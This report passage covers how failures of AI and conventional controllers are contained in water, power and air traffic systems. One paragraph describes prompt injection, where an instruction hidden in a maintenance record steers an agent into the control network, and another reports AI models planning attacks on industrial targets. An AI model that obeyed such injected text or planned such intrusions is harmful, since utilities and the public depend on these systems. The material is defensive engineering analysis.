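### Tests on water and power systems

More recent experiments measure the protection itself, mostly in simulation. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures*, tested AI pump scheduling on a year of simulated operation for 20 high-rise buildings with rooftop tanks. They scored each hour's risk by how far the tank was from half full and how much power the pumps used. Each hour, their method limits the AI component's choices to keep the running total of these scores within a fixed multiple of what a trusted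 conventional controller would have accumulated.

Electricity cost an average of $7,344 with the conventional controller. The AI component alone reduced this to $6,169, but its worst-case risk was about three times as high. The combination cost $6,690 when its risk was limited to 1.8 times the conventional controller's, and $6,872 when the limit was 1.4 times. It kept 56% of the AI component's savings at the looser limit and 40% at the stricter one.

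The limit held in every test, but it is relative to the conventional controller's performance. If that controller performs badly on some day, the combination may perform up to 1.8 times as badly. Because the limit applies to the total score, a single overflow could also still occur after many good hours, so a real tank would still need a cut-off at a fixed level.

Two other studies of water systems report fewer violations, though on little data. In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026), a machine learning method learned to control a process with several water tanks. Without a safety layer, one tank briefly fell to 44.8%, below the 45% minimum. With the safety layer, there were no violations in five rounds of learning. Because the violation was so small, the test shows little about how the layer would handle a serious error.

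*Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins* (2026) tested software that recommends control actions for a simulated wastewater plant. One version picked the actions that most resembled its training data. These were aggressive cuts in the oxygen supply, and all of them were unsafe. Stricter screening reduced the unsafe share to zero, but the test covered only three groups of scenarios, so the true rate could still be as high as 70%. Even with this screening, a third of the chosen actions were unsafe when the test extended 16 steps ahead instead of 12.

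*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested an AI controller on a simulated power grid after the loss of a transmission line. Before each action, a monitor calculated the next state of the grid and blocked the action if it would overload a line. The controller kept the grid running for an average of 50 steps out of 200 without the monitor and 158 with it. But the peak load on the most heavily loaded line still averaged 1.14 times the line's limit with the monitor, compared with 1.21 without it.

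One likely reason is that the monitor replaced a blocked action with no action, which does not relieve a line that is already overloaded. A different controller, which chose among broader changes to the grid's layout, lasted all 200 steps with the monitor and kept the peak at 0.85. On a larger grid without a forced outage, the simple controller lasted all 200 steps without a monitor. Malik's paper still contains drafting notes, so its figures deserve some caution.

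Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), in *Power System CBFs*, placed a safety filter around conventional grid controllers that do not use AI. The filter changes a command as little as possible to keep voltage and frequency within limits. The limits held in three of six simulated disturbances, but in two of those they would have held without the filter. In the other three, the equipment was not powerful enough to prevent a violation, though the filter made the violations smaller or prevented a collapse. The filter had 20 milliseconds for each calculation and met that deadline on average, but in four of the six cases its slowest calculation took longer, up to 87 milliseconds.

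*Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese, 2026) shows the effect of delay most clearly. It simulates a sudden 525-megawatt increase in demand on a test grid, again without AI. Each inverter, the device that connects a solar plant or battery to the grid, had its own filter that used only local measurements. The filters kept the frequency at the inverters within 0.07 hertz of its normal value. Violations occurred when the filters' time constant, a measure of how slowly they react, exceeded about 0.012 seconds, or when the inverters had no more power to supply. Like the tank's fallback, a grid filter protects the system only if it acts quickly enough and has capacity left.

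### When safe actions add up to harm

A monitor can work correctly and still fail to prevent a shortage. When the example utility's four schedulers all start pumping at midnight and overdraw their shared source, each monitor approves because its own tank has plenty of room and it does not measure the source.

The utility could add a monitor at the source that limits the combined flow. That monitor would need data from all four zones and a rule for deciding which zone's pumps to slow down, so it would be a limited form of central control. Even when the AI components are local, protection has to cover the whole area that could be affected by the harm it is meant to prevent.

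A series of actions that each seem safe can also use up the grid's spare capacity. Malik's monitor could miss this because it looked only one step ahead. Sha's rule is stricter because it requires that the fallback could still recover after each action. It is also harder to apply because someone has to work out whether recovery is possible from each state, which takes one multiplication for a tank but is a research problem for a national grid.

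### Systems that cannot simply stop

The simplest fallback is to stop, but this works only where stopping is safe. An aircraft in flight or a power grid cannot stop, and the example utility can stop its pumps only until its tanks run out. Such systems need a complete fallback controller that can run the service until someone repairs the AI component. For the utility, this could be a fixed pumping schedule with level switches.

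A fallback can also make things worse if it was designed for a different failure. In the Iberian blackout, conventional load shedding designed for low frequency raised the voltage further. A monitor for an AI component could do the same kind of harm if it had only one prepared response.

Stopping is safe for a driverless car in a parking space but dangerous in a junction. Industry standards use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot continue. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants the definition to include a minimum standard. He argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car that merely pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, should not qualify for the same level of automation as one that keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stop.

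### The Waymo stoppage of 20 December 2025

Smith was writing about a failure in San Francisco that involved all of these problems and an overloaded fallback. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses and turned off traffic lights across the city. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Waymo operated about 1,000 driverless taxis there. Many stopped at intersections with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle.

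Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where cars take turns. When the software is uncertain how to proceed, the car contacts a remote employee, who can advise on the safest action but does not steer the car. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of one power outage, but the outage caused a spike in requests to remote employees for confirmation. The requests formed a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages.

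A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how such a fallback can become overloaded. Suppose 1,000 cars each need one confirmation every five hours, and each confirmation takes an employee one minute. That makes 200 requests an hour, enough work for about four employees. If an outage causes every car to send a request every ten minutes, there are 6,000 requests an hour, which would take 100 employees. A company that staffs for the average load will have far too few employees when one event affects every car.

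The stopped cars also blocked each other. Smith suggests that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Waiting for advice was a cautious choice for any one car, but dozens of cars waiting in the same streets obstructed traffic. Mayor Daniel Lurie said Waymos had blocked some emergency vehicles, and he called Waymo's chief executive to have the cars taken off the road. Waymo suspended its service on Saturday evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

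Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and said the company should have suspended the service as soon as the problems began. Waymo later published an explanation that largely supports Koopman's view. Other experts at first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, which would have cut them off from all remote help. Waymo did not mention a lost connection in its explanation.

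Waymo announced that it would improve its emergency procedures and give its cars more information about regional power outages, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. The software update reduces the number of requests to remote staff by giving the cars more authority during an outage. This is reasonable if the cars handle dark signals well, as the 7,000 crossings suggest. But the update only addresses power outages. An earthquake or flood could produce a different kind of uncertainty in every car at once, and the remote staff would face the same backlog. Koopman's suggestion of suspending service early would help in those cases too, because it does not depend on the cause.

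### Keeping people able to take over

A human fallback can also weaken over the years without anyone noticing. Operators who rarely control equipment by hand lose the skill, and new staff may never acquire it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out this problem in her 1983 essay *Ironies of Automation*. Automation takes over the routine work that would have given people practice and leaves them the unusual situations, which require the most skill.

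AI components are likely to make this worse because they take over judgement as well as repetitive work. At K-water's treatment plants, software now sets the chemical doses that operators used to work out. If it failed after several years, the operators would probably take longer to work out the doses than they used to.

The hilltop tank could overflow if its operator gets out of practice. Suppose the fallback is an operator who could once stop the inflow within 5 minutes but now needs 30. The monitor should now switch to the operator at 880 cubic metres, but if nobody has measured the slower response, it is still set to 980. In the worst case, the tank would gain another 120 cubic metres before the inflow stopped, and 100 of those would overflow.

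Regular exercises can maintain the operators' skill and measure the delay. The utility could turn off the scheduler for one day a month, time how long the operators take to respond to a simulated fault, and use the slowest result to set the monitor. It would lose about a thirtieth of the scheduler's savings. Koopman similarly recommended after the stoppage that Waymo hold mock disaster drills with city officials at its test sites.

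## Dividing the physical network into zones

A failure can spread through open pipes or along power lines even if the AI components share no computers or data. Monitors can stop bad commands, and separate software can keep one AI component from disturbing another, but both leave these physical connections in place. An operator therefore has to divide the physical network to keep such failures local.

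### Splitting a power grid in an emergency

Controlled islanding is the most drastic way to divide a grid. During a cascade, operators open lines so that the grid separates into islands. A later line failure affects only the island where it happens. Lan and Zocca (2021), in *Mixed-integer linear programming approaches for tree partitioning of power networks*, call it a last resort and note that it has had limited practical use despite a large research literature.

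The procedure starts with detecting a cascade that ordinary measures can no longer stop. Islanding works best early, but at that stage it is hard to know whether the cascade would have stopped by itself, as most do.

The next step is to group the generators. All the generators on an alternating-current grid normally turn in step. After a disturbance, some speed up and slow down together, while others move against them. An island that contains groups that move against each other can lose its generators and collapse. *Online Coherence Identification Using Dynamic Time Warping for Controlled Islanding* (2017) therefore groups the generators first and then assigns every other point on the grid to one of the groups.

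The operator then has to choose which lines to open. A common aim is to cut through lines that carry little power, because this disturbs the rest of the grid least. If the operator opens *n* lines that carry flows of *f*₁ to *f*ₙ, the problem is to

minimise |*f*₁| + |*f*₂| + … + |*f*ₙ|

under four conditions. Each island must be connected internally, generators that move together must stay together, supply in each island must roughly match demand, and no remaining line may exceed its capacity. Not every method includes all four. Davarikia and Znidi (2020), in *Constraint Clustering Based Islanding Scheme For Power Networks*, impose only the condition on generators. *A Hybrid Submodular Optimization Approach to Controlled Islanding with Post-Disturbance Stability Guarantees* (2023) also requires balance and respect for line limits.

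The balance condition matters because the sum above does not measure how much load an island must shed. Suppose an island imports 300 megawatts on one line and exports 200 on another. Opening both lines adds 500 to the sum but leaves the island only 100 megawatts short. In the last step, the island's generators make up as much of that shortage as they can, and automatic load shedding disconnects enough customers to cover the rest.

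Finding the best cut is difficult because the number of possibilities grows quickly. A standard test grid with 118 points has 186 lines, and since each can be open or closed, there are about 10⁵⁶ combinations. Looking for the smallest cut does not help much, because it often separates only one or two points from the rest.

Islanding cuts each island off from its neighbours' reserves, and islands with too little generation have to disconnect customers. Separation also doesn't guarantee survival. The Spanish and Portuguese grids collapsed within seconds of losing their lines to France. Operators also have to synchronise the islands before rejoining them. Cheng and Clark (2026) plan the separation and reconnection together in *Controlled Islanding and Reconnection with Stability Guarantees via Submodular Optimization*. Their method adds up penalties for the parts it cannot keep stable and the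 lines it cuts. Once the stable islands have settled, it reconnects some of them. They tested it on simplified linear networks, so its performance on a real grid is still unknown.

### Tree partitioning

*A Spectral Representation of Power Systems with Applications to Adaptive Grid Partitioning* (Zocca, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a milder method, which Lan and Zocca call tree partitioning. Operators open some of the lines between areas but leave enough closed to keep the grid in one piece. The remaining lines between areas form no loops, so there is only one route from any area to any other. The switching itself does not require cutting off anyone's power, and operators do not have to resynchronize islands afterwards.

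A small example shows why loops matter. Suppose a grid has two triangles of lines, one with corners A1, A2 and A3 and the other with corners B1, B2 and B3. All lines are identical. A power station at A1 supplies 330 megawatts to a town at B1. In one version, a single line from A3 to B3 joins the triangles. In the other, a second line from A2 to B2 also joins them. The table gives the flow on each line, in megawatts, before and after the line from A1 to A2 fails.

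| Line | One joining line: before | One joining line: after | Two joining lines: before | Two joining lines: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1–A2 | 110 | failed | 165 | failed |
| A1–A3 | 220 | 330 | 165 | 330 |
| A2–A3 | 110 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| A3–B3 (joining) | 330 | 330 | 165 | 210 |
| A2–B2 (joining) | none | none | 165 | 120 |
| B1–B3 | 220 | 220 | 165 | 180 |
| B1–B2 | 110 | 110 | 165 | 150 |
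| B2–B3 | 110 | 110 | 0 | 30 |

With one joining line, all 330 megawatts enter triangle B at B3, whichever way they travelled through triangle A, so the failure changes nothing in triangle B. With two joining lines, the failure shifts power from the A2–B2 line to the A3–B3 line. Triangle B then receives 210 megawatts at B3 and 120 at B2, instead of 165 at each, and the flows on all three of its lines change. The changes are small here, but they could overload a line that was already close to its limit.

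Zocca and colleagues prove that the failure of one line can change the flow on another only if some loop contains both lines and passes through no point twice. In the example, such a loop passes through both triangles only when two lines join them.

The example also shows two drawbacks of tree partitioning. If each joining line could carry at most 250 megawatts, two lines could supply the town but one could not. The method also does not protect the area where the failure happens, since the flow from A1 to A3 rises to 330 megawatts in both versions.

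The proof assumes a linear model in which the flow on a line is proportional to the difference in phase angle between its ends. This difference is how far the alternating current at one end runs ahead of the current at the other. The model leaves out voltage changes and reactive power, so the guarantee would not cover a cascade that spreads through high voltage, like the Iberian one. Lan and Zocca acknowledge that nobody has proved the result for the full alternating-current equations, but they cite simulations in which tree partitions contained the overwhelming majority of line failures.

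The proof also assumes that generation and demand stay the same at every point. If the power station at A1 shut down, the town would lose its supply no matter how many lines connected the triangles.

### When a joining line fails

If the only connecting line fails, the grid splits into two islands. One has too much generation and the other too little, by exactly the amount the line was carrying. In the example, the town would lose all its power.

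In a larger grid, the generators on each side would adjust their output, which changes the flows between them and the broken line. Under droop control, the usual automatic response, generators across the whole island adjust in proportion to the change in frequency, so the disturbance can spread widely. In *Less is More*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2019) combine tree partitioning with a different conventional controller, which is designed to correct the imbalance close to the failure, involve further areas only if necessary, and shed load last. They simulated it on the 118-point grid under various patterns of demand. For most patterns, the controller kept the effects of a failure within the area where it began, and the grid consistently lost less load than under the standard control system.

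In *Interface Networks for Failure Localization in Power Systems*, Liang, Zocca and colleagues (2022) object that joining areas by single lines goes against normal reliability practice, because each line is a single point of failure and the areas can exchange less power. They propose three ways to contain failures while keeping more than one connection. The most effective uses four lines, connecting each of two points on one side to each of two points on the other.

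In the triangle example, this would mean four identical lines from A2 and A3 to B2 and B3. In the linear model, B2 and B3 would each receive 165 megawatts before and after the failure, so nothing in triangle B would change. The town could also keep its supply if one of the four lines failed. However, containing the failure completely requires matching the electrical properties of the four lines precisely, which can be difficult in practice. Liang and colleagues consider only the case of two areas that meet at two points.

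### Results on test grids

Zocca and colleagues found that almost all of the standard test grids they examined consist of one large, densely connected block with small branches attached. A line failure inside the block could affect about 80% of the other lines. Opening a few lines can considerably reduce this effect. In the 118-point grid, opening three produced four sizeable parts, and in the linear model a line failure in one part does not affect flows in the others.

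Opening lines can also overload the ones that remain. Lan and Zocca looked for the least congested partition in 40 cases, dividing ten grids into two to five areas. In 26 cases, they found a partition without any overload. In the other 14, at least one line exceeded its capacity, by 58% in the worst cases.

They then simulated cascades on seven grids by removing each line in turn. On average, the original grids lost 21.1% of their load. This fell to 14.3% with partitions that minimised the flow on the opened lines, and to 15.9% with partitions that minimised congestion. The loss on one 300-point grid fell from 35% to 10%, and two other grids also improved substantially, but three had mixed results and one did slightly worse with either kind of partition.

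These averages probably overstate the benefit for grids in general. Lan and Zocca left out two grids that lost less than 1% of their load even without partitioning. They also left out the 118-point grid because they found no workable generation plan for it after dividing it into four areas. They divided each grid before the first failure and recalculated how much each generator should produce, so the results support tree partitioning more as a precaution than as an emergency measure during a cascade. None of the methods in these tests used AI.

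### Zones in water networks

Many water utilities already divide their networks into zones called district metered areas. They close the valves on most of the pipes that cross a zone's border and put flow meters on the pipes that stay open. L-Town, a test network for comparing methods of finding leaks, has three such zones and about 10,000 consumers. As *A Multivariate Statistical Framework for Detection, Classification and Pre-localization of Anomalies* (2025) explains, a valve holds the pressure constant at the entrance to one zone, which makes its flows practically independent of the rest of the network. Another zone is on high ground and has its own tank, so it and the largest zone affect each other only through the pump that fills the tank.

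Metering each zone makes leaks easier to notice. Suppose each of the example utility's zones uses 100 cubic metres an hour at 3 a.m. A burst pipe that loses 40 cubic metres an hour raises the flow into its zone by 40% but the utility's total flow by only 10%.

Closed valves also limit how far the effects of a burst spread, but they leave less time to respond. Suppose a large burst in one zone loses 1,000 cubic metres an hour while all the tanks are full. If the zone is isolated, its pumps deliver 600 cubic metres an hour against a total outflow of 1,400, and its tank reaches the emergency reserve in under four hours. The other three zones are unaffected. If open pipes connect all four zones, the source supplies 2,000 against a total outflow of 2,600, and it takes 20 hours for all four tanks to fall to their reserves. Open pipes are therefore better unless a crew needs more than 20 hours to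 find and repair the burst.

The case for closed valves is clearer for contamination, because connected tanks don't give operators extra time in the same way. Contaminated water spreads with the flow, and closed valves keep it in the zone where it entered, unless it entered at the source that all four zones share.

Closing valves reduces pressure. If two identical pipes supply a zone equally and the utility closes one, the other must carry twice the flow. Friction in a pipe rises roughly with the square of the flow, so a pressure loss equivalent to 3 metres of water becomes about 12 metres. Customers on high ground may then have too little pressure, and firefighters may not be able to draw enough water. The zone also loses its backup supply, so if the remaining pipe breaks, it has only the water in its tank.

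A closed valve can also lower water quality by turning a through pipe into a dead end. Suppose a stretch of pipe holds 20 cubic metres of water and 10 cubic metres an hour normally flow through it, so the water stays there for two hours. If a closed valve leaves only a few customers drawing a total of half a cubic metre an hour, the water stays for 40 hours, during which disinfectant breaks down and sediment settles.

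A utility can avoid some of these drawbacks by leaving the valves open and closing them only in an emergency, but containment then depends on a working alarm and a valve that still moves. It can also resize its zones as conditions change. *A Dimensionality-Reduction Strategy to Compute Shortest Paths in Urban Water Networks* (2019) describes how to merge small districts into larger ones without splitting any of them. Every border of a large district is already a border of a small one, so the utility can switch between the two arrangements without adding valves.

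### Matching an AI component's territory to the zones

A physical boundary protects a zone from a faulty AI component only if that component doesn't also operate on the other side. If one pump scheduler runs two of the example utility's zones, a single bad forecast can empty both tanks, even if every valve between the zones is closed.

A component that spans two zones can also fail when the boundary between them works as intended. Suppose a controller manages batteries across an area of a power grid and keeps total supply equal to total demand. Operators then split the grid through the middle of that area, leaving one side with 50 megawatts too much supply and the other with 50 too little. The total imbalance is still zero, so the controller does nothing, while the frequency rises on one side and falls on the other. A separate controller on each side would have detected the imbalance there.

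Dividing one zone between two components can also lead them to duplicate each other's work. Suppose a tank needs 600 cubic metres of water and two schedulers each control some of the pumps that fill it. If neither has access to the other's plan, both may order 600, and the extra 600 will overflow unless a monitor intervenes.

It therefore makes sense to give each component exactly one physical zone. This is straightforward in a water network with fixed valves, but harder in a grid that relies on controlled islanding, because the best place to cut depends on which generators are moving together at the time. The operator could choose from a few preplanned cuts and keep each component's zone entirely on one side of every cut. This would sometimes rule out the best cut, but the controllers would still work after the separation.

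Some AI tools already account for physical connections. The leak-finding method in *Verifiable abstention makes AI leak diagnosis accountable in urban water distribution networks* (2026) first groups the points of a network into zones, using pressure and the pipes, pumps and valves between them. Two places with similar pressure do not count as neighbours unless something connects them. These zones exist only in the software, so they can help locate a leak but can't contain it unless the utility also has valves on their borders.

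### Letting machine learning choose where to cut

Researchers have started using machine learning to choose which lines to open, mainly because a trained model can respond faster than a full search. The review by Sami and Naeini covers a neural network that assigns each point on a grid to an island.

In *Adaptive Line Switching for Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems*, Sami, Biswas and Naeini (2026) used reinforcement learning to decide which power lines to disconnect during simulated cascades. After each failure, the software can disconnect one line or do nothing. The goal is to relieve overloaded lines while keeping the grid connected, so this is emergency switching rather than islanding. They trained the software on 400 cascades for each of three test grids and tested it on 100 others.

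The best version reduced the average number of lines lost, including those it opened itself, by 15% to 21%. It reduced the loss of load by 28% on the 39-point grid and 25% on the 57-point grid, but by only 5% on the 118-point grid, the largest of the three. Real national grids have thousands of points, so the benefit there may be small.

Opening poorly chosen lines did more harm than doing nothing. On the 39-point grid, a cascade took out an average of 19 lines if nobody intervened, 24 if the software opened lines at random, and 26 if it followed a fixed rule of opening the line whose loss should matter least. On the 57-point grid, the same rule increased the loss of load by 78%. A trained model that fails during a real cascade could therefore leave the grid worse off than no model would.

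Machine learning also seems to need conventional engineering alongside it. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) studied routine changes to a grid's layout and concluded that reinforcement learning alone was not sufficient. The system became reliable only when the researchers added rules based on knowledge of power grids and restricted its inputs to the loads on the lines.

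Emergency separation is a particularly risky task for a trained model. Large cascades are rare, so the model has to learn mostly from simulations, and the next real cascade may spread in a way the simulations left out. The model also needs measurements from across the grid when sensors and data links may be failing.

False alarms are another problem. A model that checks once a minute whether to split the grid runs about 526,000 checks a year. Even if only one check in a million gives a false alarm, the model will split the grid needlessly about once every two years. On most grids, cascades that require a split are probably rarer than that.

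An operator can reduce these risks by choosing the cuts in advance and having simpler equipment trigger the separation. Conventional optimisation may be fast enough to choose the cuts. The first stage of Lan and Zocca's faster method solves the same problem as controlled islanding. On grids with up to 2,848 points, the method needed at most 31 seconds to minimise the flow on the opened lines. That is too slow once a cascade has accelerated, but fast enough to update a plan every few minutes.

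A trained model could suggest better cuts, and a separate program could check that each proposed island has enough generation and no overloaded lines. Protective devices at the planned borders would open the lines when they detected that the two sides were falling out of step. If the model stopped working, the devices could still use the last plan that passed the check, or a fixed plan drawn up by engineers.

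## Separating the data connections between control systems

Valves and switches between physical zones cannot stop a failure that spreads through data connections, such as a wrong command that a faulty or hijacked server sends to all four zones of the example utility. Operators therefore divide their data networks too, a practice called network segmentation.

### Network zones and controlled crossings

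The usual method comes from IEC 62443, a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems. The operator groups equipment with similar security needs into network zones and sets up a controlled crossing, or conduit, wherever data has to pass between them. A firewall at the crossing allows only traffic that matches a list of permitted senders, recipients and message types. A pump controller, for example, might accept commands only from one control-room server. An infected office laptop then has no direct route to the pumps, though it could still reach them through the server if the server accepts connections from the office.

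To close that route, many operators put an intermediate network, often called a demilitarised zone, between the office systems and the control systems. Computers on either side exchange data only with servers in the middle. Suppliers who maintain the control equipment first log in to a closely monitored computer there, called a jump host. In their joint guidance, CISA and its partners advise operators to send any new AI connection through this existing intermediate network.

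Firewalls depend on software, so a wrong setting or a programming flaw can let unwanted traffic through. A one-way link, or data diode, uses hardware to let data travel in only one direction. It usually has a light transmitter at one end of an optical fibre and only a receiver at the other, so a software error cannot cause data to flow back. However, the receiver cannot request a lost message again, so the sender has to repeat its data and number the messages so that the receiver can detect gaps.

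CISA recommends a related design for AI, in which the control network pushes data out and the AI system has no persistent access back in. Over an ordinary connection, some traffic must still return to confirm each delivery, so this design is weaker than a one-way link. However, it is cheaper and still removes the persistent access that an intruder could use.

### Following a forecast and a command

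Suppose the pump scheduler for one of the example utility's zones runs on a supplier's computers, outside the control network.

Forecasting only requires data to travel out of the control network. A sensor measures the tank level, and the local controller records it in an archive inside the control network. Every five minutes, a server there sends the latest readings through a one-way link to a second archive in the intermediate network. The scheduler reads the second archive and forecasts demand for the next 24 hours. If the scheduler crashes or overloads that archive with requests, the pumps keep running because nothing can return through the link.

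Commands have to travel into the control network, so they need another connection. The scheduler turns its forecast into 24 hourly pumping rates and writes them to a file in the intermediate network. Once an hour, a small program inside the control network collects the file. The scheduler cannot start this connection. The program accepts the file only if it has a recent time stamp and contains exactly 24 numbers between 0 and 600, then passes the numbers to the local controller. The runtime monitor then checks each pump action against the tank level.

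| Crossing | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| One-way link | Anything sent back towards the pumps along the same route | Wrong readings, which distort the forecast |
| Intermediate network | Direct connections from outside, and surges of requests | A false schedule from someone who has taken over the scheduler |
| Collection program | Outdated or malformed files, and impossible values such as 6,000 | A plausible wrong value, such as 600 when the zone needs 300 |
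| Runtime monitor | Pumping that would overfill or drain the tank | Wasteful schedules, and a shortage at the shared source |

If the AI component only gives advice, the utility can omit the data connection into the control system. An operator reads the schedule on an office screen and types the rates into the control system. This is slower and allows typing errors, but an intruder in the scheduler would have to deceive the operator to affect the pumps.

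### Why AI strains these boundaries

AI projects create pressure for more connections, partly because models usually improve with more data. CISA lists the separation of office and control networks among the obstacles to collecting that data. Pooling operating data creates a new risk, because a central store could help an attacker plan more targeted damage. Collecting data also uses capacity on the control network. The guidance gives an invented example about generator maintenance, in which data collection must never use more than 80% of the network's capacity.

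Large models often run on remote computers, so using them adds an outside connection. Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need the internet. CISA advises buyers to ask whether a product can work on site without a continuous connection, and to have the supplier specify when the buyer can turn off the product's AI features.

Agents are the hardest to reconcile with separated systems because they are useful partly for their broad access. An agent that investigates a faulty pump might need maintenance records, live readings, the controller's program, the staff rota and the purchasing system. If firewalls keep these five systems in separate network zones, an agent with a login to all five creates a possible route between each of the ten pairs of zones.

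Language models add to this danger because they can mistake text in a document for an instruction, so a sentence in a maintenance record could cause an action in the control network. CISA identifies this problem, called prompt injection, as a security risk specific to AI. The utility can reduce the risk by letting the agent read copies of records in the intermediate network and submit any proposed change in a fixed format, as the scheduler does.

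### The US air traffic stop of 13 November 2026

In November 2026, a fault in conventional network equipment stopped departures across the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs the country's air traffic control, and its contractor L3Harris operates the telecommunications network. Airways Magazine's *Explained* points out that the same network carries voice, radar, weather and flight data, so a single fault can disrupt several functions at once.

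According to the FAA's account in Halldale Group's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop*, a flood of about 1,000 connection attempts every 4 to 5 seconds destabilised older equipment and disrupted radar feeds and communication with aircraft at 17 of the 22 en-route centres, which direct high-altitude traffic. The FAA halted departures at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and allowed them again at 8:15 p.m. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working, and all of the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely.

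The FAA found excess traffic at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. L3Harris had been installing a new router at the El Dorado site. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked both sites. The FAA then disabled the broadcast function on the routers where the problem began and, as a precaution, on about 60 similar ones. A broadcast message normally goes to every device on its part of a network, so this change limits how far a faulty router's messages can spread.

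Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, but the FAA notes that the stop did not directly cause all of them. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) reports more than 18,000 disrupted flights and 1.5 million affected passengers over three days.

Later accounts disagree about the cause. L3Harris (2026) blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change of one line from copper to fibre. Burke (2026) reports in *L3Harris Technologies* that Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the maker of the new device, replied that the device had worked exactly as configured.

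FAA head Bryan Bedford told Congress on 1 December that technicians had tried and failed to install the router on 21 October. According to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), he said that they forced the installation through on 13 November, although a flaw in the fibre line was interfering with the configuration, and that this set off a cascade on a backup copper line. The day after Bedford spoke, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators that a wrong configuration had created a data loop and that monitoring had been inadequate. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that Duffy conceded the FAA should have supervised L3Harris better, and that his department asked its inspector general to investigate the company.

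These explanations may be compatible. An incompatibility can remain harmless until a bad configuration triggers it. Bedford said that three elements had to combine before the flood could start, and Burke notes that, according to the government, 68 similar devices had caused no problems. Testing one router at a time could easily have missed such a fault.

Hanson (2026) points out in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that L3Harris did not explain why the flood reached centres across the country. For containment, how the flood spread matters more than the original fault, because a network with thousands of sites will always have a faulty device somewhere. Limiting connection attempts at each site might have helped. Suppose a site normally makes 2 attempts a second and its crossing allows no more than 10. The crossing would then reduce a flood of 250 a second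 to 10, and the site might lose service without overloading the others. This would work only if the flood came mainly from the sites themselves. If equipment elsewhere multiplied the messages, the network would need limits there too.

The stop also lasted so long partly because someone had to find the two sites before blocking them. Hanson reports that Duffy faulted L3Harris for taking too long. A boundary that people close by hand gives little protection until they know where the failure is coming from.

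### SMART, an AI planner outside the control system

Two days before the stop, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route* (Pope, 2026) reported that the FAA was extending an AI planning tool to the airspace of all 22 en-route centres. Lawmakers had earlier sought a pause in its introduction around Washington. The FAA said the outage was unrelated to the tool, which it described as a data aggregator that does not feed the air traffic control system.

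SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories) runs in the cloud and combines roughly 200 data streams, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, lists airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and airspace conditions among the inputs. SMART uses these to predict traffic flows and identify likely conflicts before flights depart. It updates its forecasts and recommendations during the day so that the FAA and airlines can agree on routes and departure times using a shared national view.

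People decide what to do with SMART's results. SMART is part of a larger platform that managers at the FAA's national Command Center will use to adjust flight schedules and trajectories (FAA, *MODERN SKIES*, 2026). Air traffic controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely apart.

SMART therefore covers the whole country and has many incoming connections, but it has little authority. The FAA says SMART does not feed the control system, which presumably means that no data passes automatically from SMART to the equipment controllers use to separate aircraft. If so, a crash or a flood of messages in SMART should not disrupt radar or radio.

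A wrong forecast could still affect traffic through the people who rely on it. Suppose SMART predicts that an airport can handle 40 arrivals an hour when it can handle 60. Managers might then delay 20 flights an hour unnecessarily, and if the same error affected many airports, delays could spread across the country. Separating the data connections protects the aircraft but does not prevent these delays.

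### Intruders can make separate parts fail together

Accidents rarely disable several well-separated components at once. If each of the example utility's four controllers fails on one day in a thousand, and the failures are independent, all four will fail on the same day about once in a trillion days. This calculation does not apply to an intruder, who can wait until he or she has access to all four and then disable them together. The intruder can also choose a hot week, when the pumps have no spare capacity.

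An intruder's chance of reaching every zone depends on how many different kinds of boundary they have to cross. Suppose there are four zones, and an attempt on each zone's boundary has a 10% chance of success. If one stolen password opens all four, the chance of reaching every zone is still 10%. If each boundary requires a different method, and success at one does not help with the next, the chance falls to 0.01%. Most real networks probably lie somewhere in between.

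AI is making such attempts easier to plan. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes tests of ten AI models that the security company Frenos published in October 2026. The models received information about industrial targets and had to work out the steps to a given objective. Three models produced complete plans in about 90% of attempts. Three others, which Frenos classed as frontier models, succeeded in 18% to 32%. The best foreign model with freely downloadable weights reached 36%. This matters because its supplier cannot withdraw it from people who misuse it.

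Frenos sells security products and did not name the models. It also measured planning, so the 90% is not a rate of successful break-ins. But the researchers used a fairly simple setup and expected better tools to improve the results. Sabin adds that industrial equipment can be sensitive to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack could disrupt a service.

These results affect how much separation an operator needs. IEC 62443 defines four security levels by the skill and resources of the attackers a network zone should withstand. If AI gives amateurs more skill, an operator who planned for amateurs may face attacks that once required specialists.

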